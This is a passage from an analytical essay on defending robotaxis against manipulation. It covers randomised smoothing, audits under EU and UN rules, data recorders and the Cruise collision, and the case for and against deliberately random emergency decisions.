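Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer, *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius *R* is about 0.64. More noise increases *R* if the probabilities stay the same, but it usually brings them closer together, which reduces *R*.

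The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. It is still probabilistic, according to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), because a computer has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies.

For images, the guaranteed radius is very small. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of total size below 0.5. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, so changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range reaches that limit. A printed shirt changes thousands of pixels. The guarantee also covers only changes measured in this way. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists work on guarantees for changes measured in other ways, and several negative results for smoothing.

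The method suits trajectory prediction better, because the input is a short list of positions and the radius can be measured as a distance on the road. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses it to calculate bounds on the predicted path, and *TrajRS* (2026) calculates a certified radius for pedestrian predictions.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much smoothing helps in practice. In the attack, another vehicle alters its recent movements by up to a set distance to mislead the predictor. A real vehicle could make these movements, so comparing sensors would not expose them. The team tested the predictors Trajectron++ and ADAPT on left turns from a driving simulator and on recordings from German roundabouts.

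The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths, with no attack and under attacks that make changes of up to 1 m. For each predictor, it uses the noise setting that the researchers singled out as improving every attacked case.

| Predictor and scene | No attack, unsmoothed | No attack, smoothed | Attack, unsmoothed | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.473 | 0.471 | 2.057 | 2.020 |
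| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 | 0.341 | 6.335 | 2.708 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.169 | 1.164 | 2.952 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.747 | 0.569 |

Smoothing more than halved the error in two of the four attacked cases but made almost no difference to Trajectron++ on left turns. The noise also has to suit the predictor. Adding a large amount of noise to the vehicle's steering and acceleration roughly doubled Trajectron++'s error on the roundabouts under the weakest attack, from 4.989 m to 10.604 m. When training also included the noise, a small amount cut the error in the same setting to 0.487 m.

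Schumann and colleagues don't say whether their attacker computed the movements against the smoothed predictor or the original one. This matters a lot given the 2018 results, because an attacker who ignores the smoothing will make it look stronger than it is. Random transformations without a proof have often failed against attackers who know about them, and the proof for smoothing covers only small changes. It is still unknown whether smoothing would protect a driving system from an attacker who averages over the noise and makes larger changes.

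Smoothing also makes a car only slightly less predictable. Averaging over many noisy copies of the input cancels most of the randomness, so the car responds in nearly the same way each time it encounters the same scene. Pedestrians can rely on it to stop as much as they could before.

### Accuracy, computing time and false alarms

In the table, smoothing tripled Trajectron++'s error on unattacked roundabouts, which would affect every ordinary journey. Smoothing also required 20 runs of the network for each prediction. Schumann and colleagues say this takes little computation, and a car can do the runs in parallel, but it has to repeat them many times a second for every nearby road user.

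Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, surveyed 237 papers and proposed scoring defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and efficiency. Of the 115 papers they classed as covering defences, 82 came from general computer vision and only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems. None of the four criteria directly measures how often a defence makes a vehicle stop unnecessarily.

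False alarms could easily outnumber attacks. If a check caused one needless hard stop every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make 400 a week. Each stop risks a rear-end collision, which Schumann and colleagues mention as a known problem with early, overly cautious autonomous vehicles.

Ignoring suspicious objects would be worse. In the running example, recognising and ignoring a painted figure prevents an expected harm of 0.25, while mistaking a real person for a painted figure adds 0.25, the same as mistaking a stumbling pedestrian for an attacker. If there is one painted figure for every 1,000 real people and the check catches 90% of the figures, it does more harm than good once it mistakes more than about one real person in 1,100 for a figure. A sensible maker would instead have the car slow down for anything doubtful, but then a painted figure can still delay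 it.

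## Auditing the vehicle, its maker and the manipulator

There is no time to investigate a painted figure while a car is slowing for it, but auditors can do so later from the recordings. They can also check beforehand how easily the car is fooled. Auditing covers four activities, which can reveal different kinds of manipulation at different times.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Manipulation it could reveal | When |
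|---|---|---|---|
| Process review | The maker's documents and procedures | Gaming that the maker never planned for; weak controls that would let an intruder in | Before approval, then every few years |
| Model test | The driving software, under staged attacks | Deceptive inputs that work; hidden responses that an intruder has trained into the model | Before release and after major updates |
| Record inspection | Logs and video from ordinary journeys | Repeated gaming by one person or at one place; unauthorised software | Days or months afterwards |
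| Incident inquiry | All the evidence about one event | How a particular person caused a particular outcome | After the harm |

These measures can get a weakness repaired before a manipulator finds it, or hold the manipulator accountable afterwards, but they do not stop an attack in progress.

### Reviewing the maker's processes

In the EU, a maker of driverless vehicles has to pass a process review before it can sell them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The maker must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling safety from design to scrapping. An approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The maker must also show that it carries out independent internal audits periodically, for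 example every two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, partly to bring their definitions closer to the UN's, according to recitals published by Europalov.

Under the original text, the maker can keep its most sensitive safety analysis on its own premises, where the authority inspects it. The analysis must cover how the car chooses emergency manoeuvres, foreseeable misuse by other road users and deliberate tampering. A maker therefore has to consider someone like the malicious pedestrian, and a reviewer could find out whether the car would ever leave the road to avoid hitting him, without revealing anything to would-be manipulators. But the authority only spot-checks that the argument is logical and that the maker has carried it out, so the checks will miss a trick that neither side thought of.

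The regulation also requires some of the behaviour that manipulators exploit. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Someone who stops a car by walking in front of it is relying on this required response.

The young man in the running example steps out too late for this guarantee to apply. If a pedestrian crosses faster than the specified speed and the car can no longer avoid a collision, the maker may have the car reduce the severity of the collision instead. The maker must first show that this is safer for the occupants and other road users. The regulation's example is prioritising braking over another manoeuvre. A similar argument could justify a car that brakes in its lane and never drives its passenger off the road.

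### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Delegates added identical rules to two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved in one another's territory. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

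The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), published in July, wrongly put entry into force within about a month.

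The new rules require the maker to provide a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They also require a safety management system, data storage, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks.

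This flexibility helps against gaming, because an authority can ask about a new trick without waiting for international negotiators to write a test for it. It also makes the outcome depend more on the maker's candour and the reviewer's skill. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the audit provisions and an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

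Britain supported the UN rules and is building its own scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company will need authorisation for a self-driving vehicle and will stay responsible for how it drives. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### Testing the model

A process review may confirm that a maker tests for deceptive inputs without showing whether the tests are adequate. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) propose three criteria for auditing the AI components directly.

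- **Validate the design.** The auditor checks how the maker used its data, which defences it chose and why, and whether any formal guarantee fits the application. A maker relying on randomised smoothing, for example, would have to explain how a guarantee against tiny changes to an image helps against a printed shirt.
- **Test robustness within the system.** An error in one component may or may not affect the car's driving. The half-metre drift that Ju and colleagues produced mattered because the predictor and planner turned it into hard braking.
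- **Test the defences within the system.** The auditor attacks the car with its protections running, to see whether they work.

The need for an audit depends on the weakness. For inputs designed to fool a model, Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider an audit useful mainly for measuring ordinary accuracy, and testers can add attacks later. They are firmer about backdoors, and want every model that goes into production audited for known ones. An attacker who can alter the training data may create a backdoor by teaching the model a secret response to a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. Ordinary accuracy tests miss it because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. There is still no reliable way to detect a backdoor, and the auditor has to try several methods.

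They also insist on an audit wherever a model might leak its users' private data. They think checks against theft of the model itself can be optional, because the loss falls on the company. This is too lenient for a car, because stolen weights also help an attacker design deceptive inputs, which endanger passengers and pedestrians.

An auditor needs full access to the model to find its worst failures. Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore recommend an independent third party with confidential access. They would keep the test attacks secret, because makers tend to tune their models to pass, and repeat the audit after significant updates or advances in attack methods. They also recommend checking the attacks. Larger changes to the input should succeed more often, and a large enough change should reduce the model to guessing. If either result is missing, the attack is probably faulty.

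A clean result has a statistical limit too. Suppose an auditor stages *n* independent attacks and none succeeds. The highest success rate *s* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *s* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Even if 3,000 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be one in 1,000. That estimate applies only to the kind of attack the auditor sampled, and a real attacker will look for a different kind.

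None of these tests addresses gaming. An auditor could test for it by measuring how long one person can hold a car in place and checking whether the car finds a safe way out. Fernández Llorca and colleagues do not propose such a test, but it would be cheap to run on a closed track.

### What the records contain

A driverless car's data recorder works like an aircraft's black box. It logs when the system was driving and how it braked and signalled, so that investigators can reconstruct events, according to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. The EU rules require it to log events including detected collisions, the start and end of emergency operation, stops to reduce risk, failures, abandoned lane changes and requests to remote staff. Each entry has the date, position, time to within a second, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The version number would help an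 investigator notice unapproved software. The maker must protect the entries against erasure.

If a pedestrian steps out at the last moment, the car will log an emergency and perhaps a collision. If he stands in front of a car that has already stopped, there may be no log entry unless the car requests help from remote staff. The list of events that must be logged doesn't include a person blocking the way, and video isn't required. Makers record video for their own purposes, so the best evidence of gaming is usually footage they chose to keep.

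The vehicle can also overwrite its oldest entries once storage is full, unless the law requires it to keep them for longer. The European Commission recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates to six months' use, or about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi that logged 50 a day would fill that space in 50 days.

A maker that keeps good records can look for gaming across its fleet. Suppose people normally block its cars at one corner three times a week, and one week they do it 12 times. If the incidents are independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more in a week about once in 14,000 weeks. A company watching 5,000 such corners would get roughly one false alarm every three weeks, which a person could easily check. Real counts vary more than this because of football matches and school holidays, so the alarm would need a higher threshold.

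Outsiders can't do this analysis with US crash data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. If someone blocks a robotaxi for ten minutes without causing a crash, the requirement doesn't cover it. This is one reason the public record of interference consists of anecdotes.

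### The Cruise collision

Crash investigators often need help from the company they are investigating. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that the data may be spread across several devices, and that investigators may need the maker's help to obtain it and special software to interpret it. A collision in San Francisco showed how relying on the maker can go wrong.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Nobody had manipulated the car, but an inquiry into a manipulated car would depend on the same kind of evidence as an inquiry into this crash.

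Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had planned to play the full video and let the regulators notice the dragging themselves. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

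In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid another $500,000. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business that had lost more than $2 billion in 2023. Losing its permits did the company far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

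A recorder that met the EU's rules would have made the omission harder. Investigators can read its entries through a standard port, and the entries must show the order of events. In this case they should have shown a detected collision followed by the start of a manoeuvre to reduce risk, showing that the car moved again after the impact. The maker must also enable the service's operator to give this data to the authorities. This protection would have worked only if the software had logged the crash properly, and Cruise's software had misclassified it.

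Only some of the changes after the crash made regulators less dependent on companies. NHTSA's settlement imposed extra reporting on Cruise alone, and the 2025 amendment gave every company more time to report. Under a 2024 California law that takes effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the maker when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which creates some record that doesn't originate with the company. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. Its main proposals predate the Cruise case but address the same dependence on companies.

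### Recording the manipulator

A car's cameras also record the people around it, and this can deter a manipulator who would rather not be found. If he knows that the car will take Action O, he expects to gain (1 − *q*)*u*. Let *r* be the probability that someone identifies him and he has to pay a fine, and let *F* be the size of the fine in the same units as *u*. Manipulation stops paying when

*rF* ≥ (1 − *q*)*u*.

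If *q* is 0.75, *u* is 1 and *F* is 5, the right-hand side is 0.25, so *r* must be at least 5%, with no change needed in how the car drives.

If the manipulator only wants to stop the car, *q* is close to zero because he almost always succeeds. His expected gain is then 1, and *r* has to reach 20% to deter him if the fine stays the same. Deterring this kind of prank therefore requires a much better chance of identification or a larger fine, even though the prank does less damage than forcing a car off the road.

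*r* depends on more than a clear recording. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the maker keeps a usable video, a 25% chance that the police then pursue the case, a 50% chance that they identify the man and a 50% chance that a court fines him. Multiplying these gives an *r* of 5%. Better cameras could raise it to 6.25% at most, while a police force that pursued every case would raise it to 20%.

The Denver man had escaped identification after at least 30 attacks. If each attack had carried an independent 5% chance of a fine, he would have had about a 21% chance of avoiding one through 30 attacks (0.95³⁰), so his record alone doesn't prove that *r* was below the threshold. The prosecutors' first decision, to treat the egging as a civil matter, is more telling because it made the criminal fine zero, and a fine of zero can't deter anyone whatever the value of *r*.

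Prosecutors have acted where the damage or danger was plain. In 2018, police in Chandler, Arizona, arrested a man who had pointed a gun at a Waymo van with a safety driver inside, and he faced a charge of aggravated assault. In 2024, San Francisco prosecutors brought 17 vandalism charges against one person after someone slashed the tyres of 17 Waymos. Both cases used ordinary criminal law and could have been brought if the vehicles had no software. They offer little assurance that prosecutors would act against someone who merely stands in front of a car.

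Recording is even less effective against deceptive inputs. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that attackers go unpunished when nobody can detect their attacks. If a camouflaged van makes a robotaxi brake hard, the log will show a perception error and the video will show an oddly painted van. The maker may well fix the error without suspecting an attack.

### Reading intent, and filming everyone else

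An investigator can spend hours on a judgement that the car had to make in half a second. Video may show a pedestrian waiting for a robotaxi, letting human drivers pass and laughing as he steps out, but often it will show only a man stepping off a kerb. Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish the "probable cause" sought in a crash investigation from the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed in a criminal court. A video can easily establish that the man caused the stop but still leave reasonable doubt about whether he meant to.

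Repetition is better evidence of intent. One stop might be carelessness, but a person who stops ten robotaxis in a week is almost certainly doing it on purpose. To detect this pattern, the maker has to recognise the person from one car to the next, by face or number plate. The same software could recognise everyone else the fleet passes, nearly all of whom have done nothing to the cars. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police had already obtained footage from self-driving cars to investigate unrelated crimes.

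The EU rules partly protect people connected with the car. When investigators download the driving-system entries together with the crash recorder's data, those entries must leave out the date, the time and anything that identifies the vehicle, its user or its owner. This does not protect a passer-by recorded on a maker's video. A maker could keep only the minute before and after each obstruction and delete everything else within a day. That would preserve evidence of a single incident while intruding much less on privacy, but someone would still have to compare faces across the saved clips to find a man who obstructs cars every week.

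Delay is harder to reduce. A new way of stopping robotaxis can spread through a city in a weekend, while the EU's example of an internal audit cycle lasts two years. At Waymo's reported rate, a fleet would complete about 52 million paid rides between audits. Makers can search their logs much sooner, but they need examples of the manipulation to know what to search for, and the most dangerous kinds are rare. Fernández Llorca and colleagues know of no real-world case of poisoned training data in an autonomous vehicle, so an auditor looking for one has only laboratory examples.

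## Deliberate uncertainty in the decision rule

Deliberate uncertainty is meant to deter people from trying to manipulate a car, whereas an audit may identify a manipulator days or months after he has stopped one. The maker programs the car to choose partly at random, so that even someone who has read the decision rule can't be sure what the car will do. Osório and Pinto call this internal uncertainty because it is in the car and not only in what people know about it. Unlike random resizing or smoothing of camera images, it is meant to make the car's response itself hard to predict.

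### Adding noise to the comparison

In the running example, the car compares the expected harm of leaving the road (0.25) with the expected harm of staying on it (0.5), and leaves. Osório and Pinto add noise to this comparison. Let *m* be the difference between the two expected harms:

*m* = (1 − *q*) × *d_passenger* − (1 − *p*) × *d_pedestrian*.

The car calculates *m* + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a new random number for each encounter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. It protects its passengers (Action I) if the result is zero or more. The probability of Action I is therefore

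μ = Φ(*m* / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.75, *m* is −0.25. If σ is 1, μ is 0.401, which is above the deterrence threshold of one third, so manipulation is no longer worthwhile. If σ is 0.5, μ is 0.309, which is below the threshold, so manipulation is still worthwhile.

Osório and Pinto then swap *p* and *q*, so that staying on the road has an expected harm of 0.25 and leaving it 0.5. Without noise the car always stays, and a malicious pedestrian can only lose. To deter him, μ must now exceed two thirds, because he would gain more if the car left the road and lose less if it stayed. Noise of 0.5 lowers μ from 1 to 0.691, which still deters him. Noise of 1 lowers it to 0.600. His expected gain is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and his expected loss 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the noise has created an incentive for him.

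The table adds a column that is not in Osório and Pinto's paper. It multiplies the chance of the more harmful action by the extra harm that action does, which is 0.25 in both scenes.

| Scene | Noise (σ) | μ | Threshold | Does manipulation pay? | Extra harm per innocent emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road does less harm | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | Yes | 0 |
| Leaving the road does less harm | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.333 | Yes | 0.077 |
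| Leaving the road does less harm | 1 | 0.401 | 0.333 | No | 0.100 |
| Staying does less harm | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | No | 0 |
| Staying does less harm | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.667 | No | 0.077 |
| Staying does less harm | 1 | 0.600 | 0.667 | Yes | 0.100 |

Noise of 0.5 is a poor choice in the first scene. It causes innocent people about three-quarters of the extra harm that noise of 1 would, and the manipulator still benefits.

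Osório and Pinto chose these noise levels to show both effects, not as recommendations, and σ = 1 is very large. Suppose that leaving the road is certain to hurt nobody and staying on it is certain to hit the pedestrian. Then *m* is −1, and with σ = 1 the car stays on the road 16% of the time, hitting a pedestrian it could have avoided safely. The noise would not even deter manipulation here, because a pedestrian who can't hurt the passengers has nothing to gain from manipulating the car.

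No single level of noise suits every scene either. In the first scene in the table, σ must be at least 0.58 to deter the manipulator, and in the second it must be at most 0.58 to avoid tempting him. A maker could satisfy both by setting σ to 0.58. But if the expected harms are 0.4 for leaving the road and 0.5 for staying on it, σ must be at least 0.72 to deter him, which is too high for the second scene.

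### The limit of symmetric noise

Even a large amount of this noise would not deter the rare manipulator who places a very high value on harming the passengers. Osório and Pinto don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula.

The noise is symmetric, so it is as likely to push the comparison towards the passengers as towards the pedestrian. When the rule favours the pedestrian, *m* is negative, and Φ(*m* / σ) stays below one half however large σ becomes. Unlimited noise would only turn the decision into the toss of a fair coin. In the first scene, with the manipulator's own loss *d* equal to 1, the threshold simplifies to

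*u* / (*u* + 2),

which reaches one half when *u* is 2. Symmetric noise therefore can't deter anyone who enjoys the passengers' harm at least twice as much as he dreads a collision.

A maker could bias the noise towards Action I. It would have to raise μ to five sixths to deter someone with a *u* of 10. The car would then take the more harmful action in five out of six such emergencies, which amounts to passenger priority with occasional exceptions.

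### Randomising only in exposed scenes

Osório and Pinto see a trade-off between the two scenes because, they argue, nobody can have uncertainty selectively: "Uncertainty either exists or not, for good or bad." This is reasonable for secrecy, since a maker can't choose the scenes in which people are ignorant, but it isn't true of randomness that the maker programs. The car calculates which action does less harm before it adds any noise, so it can add noise in one kind of scene and not in the other.

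The following rule is a derivation from their model, not their own proposal:

- If staying on the road does no more harm than leaving it, always stay.
- Otherwise the scene is exposed to manipulation, so stay with a probability equal to the deterrence threshold.

In the first scene, this rule sets μ at one third instead of 0.401, so the extra harm per innocent emergency falls from 0.100 to 0.083. In the second scene, μ stays at 1, with no extra harm and still nothing for the manipulator to gain. If the two scenes are equally common, the average extra harm is 0.042, compared with 0.100 when noise is set to 1 in both.

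The maker still has to guess the threshold. The car can estimate *p*, *q* and the losses of ordinary people, but *u* and *d* describe what a stranger wants and fears. If the maker assumes that *u* is 1 but it is really 1.5, the threshold is 0.43 and a μ of one third fails to deter him. Any safety margin above the threshold would also add to innocent people's losses.

Osório and Pinto's remark also remains true in one important respect. Even if the car randomises only in exposed scenes, it can't single out the manipulator, so everyone else who happens to enter such a scene faces the same random choice.

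### What innocent people pay

Whether the randomness is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it prevents for each innocent emergency. If μ is one third in the first scene, and we leave out people's concern for one another's losses (α = 0), the randomness adds 0.083 to the harm in each innocent emergency. Each attack it deters spares the passengers a loss of 0.25. The randomness therefore reduces total harm only if it deters more than one attack for every three innocent emergencies.

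Concern for others makes the test harder to pass because it increases the harm from innocent accidents on both sides, while an attacker feels no concern for the passengers. If α is 0.5, the maker must deter one attack for every two innocent emergencies.

Some attackers will try anyway. The passengers' expected loss in such an attack falls from 0.25 to 0.167, but the attacker now also has an expected loss of 0.167. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the attacker's injuries should count.

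The break-even point can be worked out for other scenes. Let *a* be the expected harm of leaving the road and *b* the larger expected harm of staying on it. If the manipulator gains as much as the passengers lose, and fears a collision as much as other pedestrians do, the number of deterred attacks needed per innocent emergency is

(*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*).

Randomness is easiest to justify when the car's two possible actions carry similar risks. If the risks are 0.4 and 0.5, one deterred attack for every nine innocent emergencies is enough. If leaving the road is much safer, at 0.05 against 0.5, the maker needs about four deterred attacks for every five innocent emergencies.

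Emergencies on real roads are unlikely to come close to these ratios. None of the incidents described in Denver and San Francisco involved a pedestrian making a robotaxi swerve off the road, whereas careless people step into traffic every day. A manufacturer that randomised its vehicles' emergency manoeuvres would probably injure more people than it protected.

Blocking a car is much more common, and a small probability of refusing to stop is enough to deter it. In the earlier example, the probability was one in 5,001 for a car that would hit the man in half of its refusals. But if the delay bothers the passengers as much as the prank amuses the prankster, the formula gives a break-even ratio of almost exactly one, meaning about one deterred prankster for every innocent person in the car's way. This is because each refusal, though rare, does so much damage that the expected harm to an innocent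 pedestrian is about as large as the harm from the delay that a deterred prankster would have caused.

If each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly paid rides met one innocent pedestrian in the road, and pedestrians behaved as they do now, cars following a one-in-5,001 rule would drive at about 100 of them a week and hit 50.

### Sequential Chicken

Robotics researchers arrived at deliberate uncertainty while trying to solve a different problem, the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that always gives way stops making progress because people learn to walk in front of it. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) proposed Sequential Chicken as a model of such encounters, and later work turned it into a vehicle controller.

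A pedestrian and a car approach a point where their paths cross. The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both sides choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time. If they arrive together, each receives a penalty. The model also measures this penalty in seconds, as the delay someone would accept to avoid it.

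A computer solves the game backwards from the crossing point. Each pair of positions is a small game with four outcomes, one for each combination of speeds. Each outcome leads to positions whose value the computer has already calculated. The computer finds the Nash equilibrium of the small game, uses its payoff as the value of the current positions, and then moves one step further back.

In this equilibrium, two evenly placed sides each slow at random, with a probability that rises towards one half as they approach. There is always some chance that neither slows. Once one side slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first.

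With a single turn, the game reduces to Millard-Ball's trade-off, except that the car now sometimes fails to stop by design. If yielding delays the pedestrian by one second and a collision is as bad for her as losing *C* seconds, she has a reason to yield once the car fails to stop more often than once in *C* encounters.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) calls this small risk of collision a credible threat. Fox put the argument most strongly in a response to a public consultation by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales. He said that a vehicle must be able to hit people, or penalise them in some other way, "in order to make any progress at all", though it would carry out the threat extremely rarely.

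That claim now looks too strong. Robotaxis are well known for stopping for people, and they still complete their journeys. Most pedestrians evidently don't exploit this at every opportunity, whether from courtesy, habit or doubt about the technology. The claim may still hold on the busiest streets, or in the future, once more people have learned that the cars stop.

The party that would lose less in a collision also has an advantage in the game. Camara and Fox report that the more vulnerable party yields more often. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* instead describes the stronger party yielding less often while the pedestrian behaves as before. In both accounts, the car wins more of the encounters. Camara and Fox point out that buying a heavy car can therefore be rational for a driver in a hurry, and that this could lead to an arms race.

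Sequential Chicken models a pedestrian who wants to cross first. It provides no defence against someone who stands in front of a car, like the man who trapped Doug Fulop's Waymo. To keep the game finite, its designers left out the option of stopping, so both sides always move forward at one of two speeds.

### The experiment with a real vehicle

In April 2026, Soni and Fox published the experiment mentioned earlier, which they describe as the first to test the game with a real vehicle and human volunteers. They used OpenPodcar2, a small one-person autonomous vehicle. When the vehicle's path conflicted with the pedestrian's, its controller chose randomly between full and half speed every half second, using the probabilities the game prescribed. They set the game's collision cost at 100 seconds.

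Safety rules made the encounter very slow. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to take small steps, one foot per tile, which cut their walking speed to less than a third of normal. A researcher on board held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go. The instructions described this safeguard and explained that the vehicle would sometimes let the volunteers pass and sometimes try to go first.

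Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. Soni and Fox identified 572 of the 5,773 recorded data points as conflict states, in which the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The probability of yielding followed an S-shaped curve, from almost zero at 4 m to nearly one close to the crossing point. The game-theoretic model fitted the data best with a collision penalty of 3 seconds.

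The 43% is not evidence that the random threat made people give way, because the paper reports no condition in which the vehicle always yielded. The same volunteers might have let such a vehicle go first just as often. To produce more conflicts, the researcher also moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. This pushes the results towards an even split whatever the volunteers do. The 572 conflict states are not independent encounters, because one crossing can supply several.

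The three-second figure also needs care, because nobody would accept a real collision to save three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers trusted the researcher to stop the vehicle, or that they were avoiding an uncomfortably close approach as well as a collision. Camara and Fox describe earlier work in which two people walking towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as though a collision were only as bad as a delay of about three seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, participants would accept almost any delay to avoid it. The contrast suggests that people respond to how dangerous the encounter seems. That is encouraging for the theory, but it is a problem for a car that people regard as harmless. In the single-turn version of the game, if a collision is only as bad as a three-second delay, the car has to refuse a third of the time.

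Three emergency stops may be the most relevant result for gaming. The volunteers involved said they had deliberately tested the person holding the switch and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They had learned that the vehicle was guaranteed not to hit them, and they exploited that guarantee. The argument for deliberate uncertainty predicts this behaviour, although three stops in 540 crossings don't establish a rate and the volunteers explained their motives only afterwards.

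### Chance, blame and the law

Under the harm-minimising rule, someone who stumbles in front of the car in the running example has no risk of being hit. With μ at one third, he has a one-in-six chance of being hit, and the rule exposes him to that risk to discourage somebody else. Osório and Pinto accept that internal uncertainty may get little support where lives are at stake. They think it suits decisions that people can easily learn to predict and that don't endanger lives.

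FiveAI, a developer of self-driving systems, told the law commissions that pedestrians who fail to move out of a vehicle's way could reasonably expect some possibility of injury, as they do with human drivers. But a human driver who fails to stop has usually made a mistake, whereas a manufacturer that programs one refusal to stop in 5,001 has decided in advance that some people will be hit.

A better reply is that the rule could leave everyone safer. If the randomness deterred enough attacks to pass the break-even test, a person equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian would face less expected harm and might agree to the rule in advance. This argument fails for people who walk everywhere and never ride in a robotaxi, because they would take on the risk so that passengers could be safer. It also depends on how many attacks the randomness would deter, which nobody has measured.

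Liability would be a problem for the maker. After an accident, the car's records would show that it had calculated an expected harm of 0.25 for leaving the road and 0.5 for staying on it, and had stayed. An injured pedestrian's lawyer could use this as strong evidence. The maker could promise to compensate anyone hurt by a random choice, which might be affordable if the randomness really prevented more harm than it caused. But compensation would not settle a criminal case. Camara and Fox warn that a court might treat such a death as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than manslaughter, because someone wrote the collision into the program. They are roboticists, not lawyers, and cite no such prosecution, but few engineers would want to take that risk.

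In 2018 the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked whether an automated car should ever drive towards pedestrians in a way that risks touching, and possibly injuring, anyone who doesn't move. They noted that a human driver with right of way might edge forward through a crowd, but that this would be unacceptable if the crowd had gathered around a casualty. An automated car might not recognise the difference, they said. Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Deafblind UK, a charity, would accept it only if the car could always stop before touching someone who couldn't see it, hear it or get out of the way. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately allowing contact, and thought the latter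 was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

These opinions were given in a consultation and have no legal force. Existing rules are a more serious obstacle. The commissions cited a UN resolution under which automated driving systems should "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users. A car that deliberately refuses, even rarely, to allow for a pedestrian's mistake is hard to reconcile with this. The EU's approval rules are more specific. They require the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, which on its face rules out even one refusal in 5,001. Even when a collision is unavoidable, the maker has to show that the car's response is the safer one. A rule that sometimes picks the more harmful action could meet that test only through its deterrent effect, for which there is no field evidence.

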